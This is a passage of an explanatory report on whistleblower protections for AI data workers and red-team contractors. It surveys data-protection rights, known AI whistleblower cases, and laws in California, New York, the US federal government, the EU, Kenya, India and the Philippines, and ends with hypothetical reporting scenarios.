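Data-protection law gives rights to anybody whose personal data a company holds, so a freelancer who can't bring a claim as an employee may still be able to use it. She can ask for a copy of her data, which may include her quality scores and notes about her account, and she can contest some decisions that a company leaves entirely to software. Someone like the Outlier worker who lost access over an unspecified breach of policy might be able to use these rights to find out what the alleged breach was. A regulator can also fine a company up to 4% of its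 worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations.

The law is much less useful for raising a warning about a model. A rater who makes an access request might get back her own comments on a dangerous answer, but she won't learn whether anybody at the lab read them. And a false claim about two medicines usually contains no personal data. Such complaints also tend to take years, so it is too early to judge what those against Scale AI will achieve.

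### How few known whistleblowers were data workers

AIWI, which also examined the labs' whistleblowing policies, has identified more than 70 cases of whistleblowing. It has published 22 of them, six about named people and 16 about anonymous sources.

None of the six named people was a data worker. Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson were researchers at Google, Daniel Kokotajlo was a researcher at OpenAI, Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook, Lukasz Krupski was a technician at Tesla, and Shane Jones was an engineer at Microsoft. Jones came closest to doing a data worker's job, because he tested Microsoft's image generator in his spare time and found that it would make violent and other harmful pictures. He told the company, then regulators and the public. AIWI records that Microsoft changed the product and that Jones still works there.

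AIWI also lists effects on a product in two other cases. Google abandoned the project Poulson had objected to, and Tesla recalled two million vehicles after Krupski raised concerns about its driver-assistance system. American regulators had been investigating that system independently, so the recall can't be credited entirely to him. AIWI links Haugen and Kokotajlo with new laws.

AIWI's overview doesn't give the jobs of its anonymous sources. Six of the 16 cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. At least one may involve data workers, since AIWI mentions xAI's missing reports of child abuse material, which also featured in coverage of what xAI's data workers had seen. AIWI also mentions concerns that xAI's safety staff raised without result. So no source in the collection is confirmed to be a data worker, and probably few are.

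AIWI's collection doesn't prove that data workers rarely have anything to report. AIWI looked for cases about safety at leading AI companies, which would exclude most disputes at vendors, and a contractor whose warning nobody noticed would not appear in any collection. This selection also weakens AIWI's finding that every named case had an impact on the company, especially since AIWI counts public scrutiny as an impact.

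Most of the named whistleblowers had first raised their concerns inside the company. They also knew the product, the people in charge of it and often the documents that supported their case. A contractor working under a code name may have none of this. When she goes to the press, she can describe what was on her screen, but a journalist or regulator still has to find out what the company knew and decided.

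### Results by channel

The table separates effects on the product from effects on the people who spoke out. It includes the xAI disclosures because xAI later restricted Grok, though only after images Grok generated caused a public scandal.

| Channel | Who listened | What changed in the product | What happened to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish newspapers, on Meta's glasses | Regulators, legislators, and lawyers for buyers and bystanders | Nothing known to result from the annotators' accounts | 1,108 lost their jobs; retaliation is alleged but not shown |
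| American press, on xAI | Readers, and later reporters covering the scandal | No known change before the scandal | Some had already quit; no known punishment for speaking |
| Letter to Congress, on Bard | The press; Congress later asked about working conditions | No known change | Appen dismissed six raters, then reinstated them, according to their union |
| Organising at GlobalLogic | The Alphabet Workers Union and the press | No known change | More than 200 dismissals in 2025; two complaints to the labour board |
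| Kenyan courts, on Facebook moderation | Judges, who let the case against Meta proceed | None; the claims concern pay, dismissal and health | An order for back wages; compensation undecided; Sama in liquidation |
| Kenyan worker associations | Journalists, researchers and lawyers | No known change | Mutual support and a public voice |
| Data-protection complaints against Scale AI | European regulators | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
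| Named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection | Regulators, legislators and the public | Changes in three of six cases, not all due to the whistleblower | None was a data worker; at least one kept his job |

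## Which laws protect a contractor who reports a danger?

A contractor who reports a danger in an AI model has the best legal protection in the European Union, some in New York, and little in California, where most of the leading American labs are based. Kenya, India and the Philippines, where vendors employ many annotators, have hardly any laws specifically for whistleblowers in private companies.

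How useful a law is to a data worker depends on whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what they can win if somebody punishes them for reporting. A gap in any one of these can make the law useless to her. For example, if a rater reports a danger that is legal, a law that covers contractors but protects only reports of lawbreaking won't help her.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | What they can win |
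|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lab employees with certain safety duties | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people at work | Court orders and legal fees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages; the state can also fine the employer up to $10,000 |
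| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and most individual contractors | Breaches of law; dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor, then a public body | The job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | Regulators, Congress, people at work | The job back, lost pay, compensation |
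| Federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual | Suspected breaches of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | A defence if sued, but no job protection |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, freelancers, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Depends on the country |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include death or injury from loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer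 in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that it is not yet clear whom the definition covers. It could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people in charge of catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot's bad advice about two medicines could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting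 this definition.

Covered employees may also report breaches of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about how a lab manages catastrophic risk. For either kind of report, they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that they are right. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper.

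If the lab retaliates, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

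Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages. LawAI believes an employee could still get damages through the rest of the Labor Code. It is more worried that the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, while a "large" developer is by definition one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

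It is also unclear what a report would achieve. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger doesn't involve a breach of the law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports, which will give the public its first idea of whether anyone uses the system.

### How contractors lost their protection

The bill covered contractors until its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from July, describes protection for employees and contractors of large developers. The draft it analyzed would also have barred labs from using contracts to stop outside companies that assess catastrophic risks, or those companies' staff, from warning the attorney general, a federal authority or the lab itself. A vendor's red-team staff would have had a good claim to this protection.

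The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 2 September version, lists contractors among the people it would protect. Amendments three days later removed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again on 11 September and noted that, as a result, third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" would have no protection under these rules.

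The public record doesn't show who asked for the change. When the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, he said he couldn't recall the details. His office later declined to name the people involved.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that its coverage was narrowed because protecting too many people would raise the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and because the labs wanted to keep their trade secrets. These concerns are reasonable, since a lab may have far more contractors than employees and knows less about them. But SB 53 protects reports only to officials and certain people at work, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who gave a lab's secrets to a rival or a reporter would have had no protection under the earlier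 draft either.

Three business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed any special whistleblower rules for AI. They argued that existing law already protects people who report illegal acts, and that illegality is a clear standard, whereas researchers can disagree about what counts as a danger. That argument supports limiting what people may report, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have less protection than an employee who reports the same thing.

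LawAI sees an advantage in the narrow definition because people responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports. By that reasoning, a contractor who has spent a week breaking a model's safeguards should qualify too. An expert panel convened by Newsom recommended covering contractors, and the Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways cover them.

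A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and any employee can report a lab's false statement about safety. Neither has to prove the danger first. Some criticism of SB 53 therefore goes too far. The Public Press says the law gives no protection before harm occurs, except for a predicted AI catastrophe, and a campaigner it quotes says whistleblowers would have to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause.

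### Can a vendor's worker count as an employee?

Employees outside SB 53's definition can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees who report a breach of any law, including SB 53, to the government or to someone at work with authority over them or the power to fix the problem. The lawbreaker doesn't have to be their employer, so a vendor's employee could use the section to report a lab's false safety statement. But it doesn't protect independent contractors or cover reports of dangers that break no law.

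A freelancer could argue that the vendor has misclassified him. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company that hires him can show that he is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. Red-teaming is the usual business of a vendor that sells red-teaming, so some freelancers would have a strong case, although the state exempts various professions and types of contract. If he won, he would be the vendor's employee and section 1102.5 would protect him, but SB 53 still wouldn't, because it binds only frontier developers.

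To use SB 53, the contractor would probably have to show that the lab also employed him. In wage cases, California's Supreme Court has held that a company employs people if it controls their wages, hours or working conditions, and that a worker can have more than one employer. A lab that sets the guidelines and the time per task, and decides who stays on a project, has some of that control. But a court might not apply a test from wage law to a whistleblower, and the contractor would also need to have the safety duties in SB 53's definition of a covered employee. LawAI, which doesn't discuss joint employment, thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. Someone who picks up two-hour tasks would find that much harder to argue.

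SB 53's wording may also help certain contractors, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain duties without saying who the employer must be. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, think a good lawyer could argue that the law covers them. That argument is difficult to make because legislators removed a clause covering suppliers' staff from the bill. Ganz and Koch also warn that NDAs can still silence outside evaluators.

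### New York's broader law

New York's general whistleblower law gives contractors much more protection. Section 740 of its Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, defines "employee" to include former employees and individual independent contractors who further an employer's business and are not employers themselves. It protects them from retaliation for reporting anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A danger to a single person may be enough, according to LawAI.

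Before going to a public body, a worker must normally tell a supervisor and give the employer a chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is serious and imminent or she reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence. If the employer punishes her, she has two years to sue, and a jury can hear the case. But if the court finds her claim baseless, it can order her to pay the employer's legal costs.

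The law may not protect vendor staff who report a fault in a lab's model, because the danger must come from an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". The vendor can reply that the model isn't its own. A rater could answer that the danger is the vendor's practice of making unqualified people rate medical answers. A supervisor who receives a report must also belong to the employer's organisation, so a message to the lab's safety team might not be protected. A red-team contractor hired directly by the lab has neither problem.

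New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, had separate protection for employees and contractors when the legislature passed it in 2025. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December relies on section 740 instead, the Public Press reports.

### Federal law and NDAs

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, and employers could not force them into private arbitration. As in New York, though, a vendor's worker would have to work out which company counts as her employer.

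In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals before it. Any bill this Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, this could include the whistleblower rules in SB 53, which gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 are less likely to be overridden because they are general employment laws.

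A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, already gives contractors and others immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors. A company that leaves it out can still sue a worker over a disclosure the immunity doesn't cover, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the act.

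This immunity can make it much safer to ask a lawyer about an NDA. But it covers only suspected lawbreaking, and it doesn't stop a vendor from ending a contract or expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce an NDA that hid a crime. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has a separate rule that forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. A contractor could rely on that rule if a lab had misled its investors about safety.

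### The European Union

Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, the self-employed, and anyone "working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". A rater can therefore qualify for protection even if there are several companies between her and the lab.

A contractor can report to her employer or go straight to a public authority. She may go to the press if the authorities don't act in time, or if she has good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Under the directive, ending a freelance contract early counts as retaliation. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did. An NDA can't take these rights away, and she doesn't break one by disclosing information if she reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal a breach covered by the directive.

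The EU Whistleblower Directive's weak point is that it covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection, so it doesn't cover every danger. Under Articles 87 and 113 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the directive applies to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. It protected someone who reported such a breach earlier only if the same conduct also broke EU law in one of the other areas.

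The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool before that date, in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish, and the office can ask them follow-up questions. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the tool if their own government offers no channel with comparable expertise. Someone in California could use it, but an American court would not have to apply European rules against retaliation.

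The lab's legal duties still matter, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Evidence that a lab knew about a widespread danger and left it out of its assessment might show a breach of that duty, though a single wrong answer about two medicines would be unlikely to.

### Kenya, India and the Philippines

An annotator's rights normally depend on where she works, not on where the lab is. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower rules apply only to employment contracts under California law, so they don't cover a Kenyan employed by a Kenyan vendor. A freelancer's contract with an international platform may specify another country's law, and perhaps require private arbitration that she can't afford.

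Kenyan politicians have debated general whistleblower bills for more than a decade, but Parliament had not passed one by mid-2025. The Bribery Act protects people who report bribery. Under the Employment Act, an employer can't fairly dismiss someone for making a complaint against it, unless the complaint is irresponsible and unfounded. But a warning about a foreign lab's model is not obviously a complaint against the employer.

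India's 2014 Whistle Blowers Protection Act concerns wrongdoing by public officials, and the government had not brought it into force by 2025. Indian companies listed on a stock exchange, and some others, must give their directors and employees a way to raise concerns, which could help an employee of a large Indian vendor but not a freelancer. The Philippines protects witnesses to serious crimes and bans retaliation against employees who complain about their wages, but it has no general law for whistleblowers in private companies.

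Support groups fill part of the gap. AIWI, an AI whistleblowing non-profit, connects insiders at leading labs with free legal and technical advice. The Signals Network in the United States represents technology whistleblowers, and the Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa offers legal help across the continent. Foxglove, a British legal group, has backed the Facebook moderators' cases in Kenya. These groups can help a worker decide what to disclose and find a lawyer or a careful journalist, but they can't force a vendor to keep her on.

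### Three hypothetical reporters

A freelance red-team contractor in California might get a model to give what looks like expert help with making a deadly virus. SB 53 is meant to address this kind of danger, unless the same information is already public elsewhere, but its whistleblower protections apply only to covered employees, and the contractor isn't one. The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but it doesn't have to read them, and a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone usually doesn't count as an incident.

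The contractor has more protection if he can point to a broken law. For example, the lab may have published a summary saying that its tests found no such risk, when he has reason to think it knew otherwise. He can report this in confidence to a lawyer or the attorney general with immunity from trade-secret claims. If a court later decides that he was the vendor's employee, section 1102.5 would also protect him from retaliation. But he first needs to know which lab's summary to read, and he may know his project only by a code name.

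Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act would protect a rater employed by a vendor there who reports that a chatbot keeps telling users two medicines are safe together when they are not. The act goes further than the EU directive because it covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, whether or not they break EU law. She can tell her employer, or tell the lab directly if she reasonably believes the lab is responsible. If she doesn't know which authority to contact, the Protected Disclosures Commissioner can pass her report to the right one. The act cancels any part of her NDA that would stop her from reporting. If the vendor dismisses her for reporting, she can claim up to five years' pay.

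The vendor could argue that the Irish act doesn't protect her, because it excludes problems that a worker or her employer has the job of detecting, and the vendor pays her to find bad answers. But the exclusion doesn't apply if the employer itself did something wrong, so she would have a good reply if the vendor had told her to keep passing those answers or had ignored her warnings.

An annotator in Nairobi labels footage from smart glasses and realises that the people in it did not agree to be recorded. Her best route is Kenya's data-protection commissioner, who can investigate a vendor that handles personal data in the country. She could also report it to a European regulator if the footage seems to come from Europe. If the lab used the footage to train a general-purpose model, she could try the AI Office's reporting tool too. The European offices can act against the lab, but they can't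 protect her job in Nairobi.

A Kenyan court can award a worker up to 12 months' pay if her employer dismisses her for complaining. That would be about $3,600 at the roughly $301 a month that workers earned at Sama's delivery centre. If the client ends its contract and the vendor lays off everybody, she would first have to prove that her report was the reason, using records that the client holds in another country.
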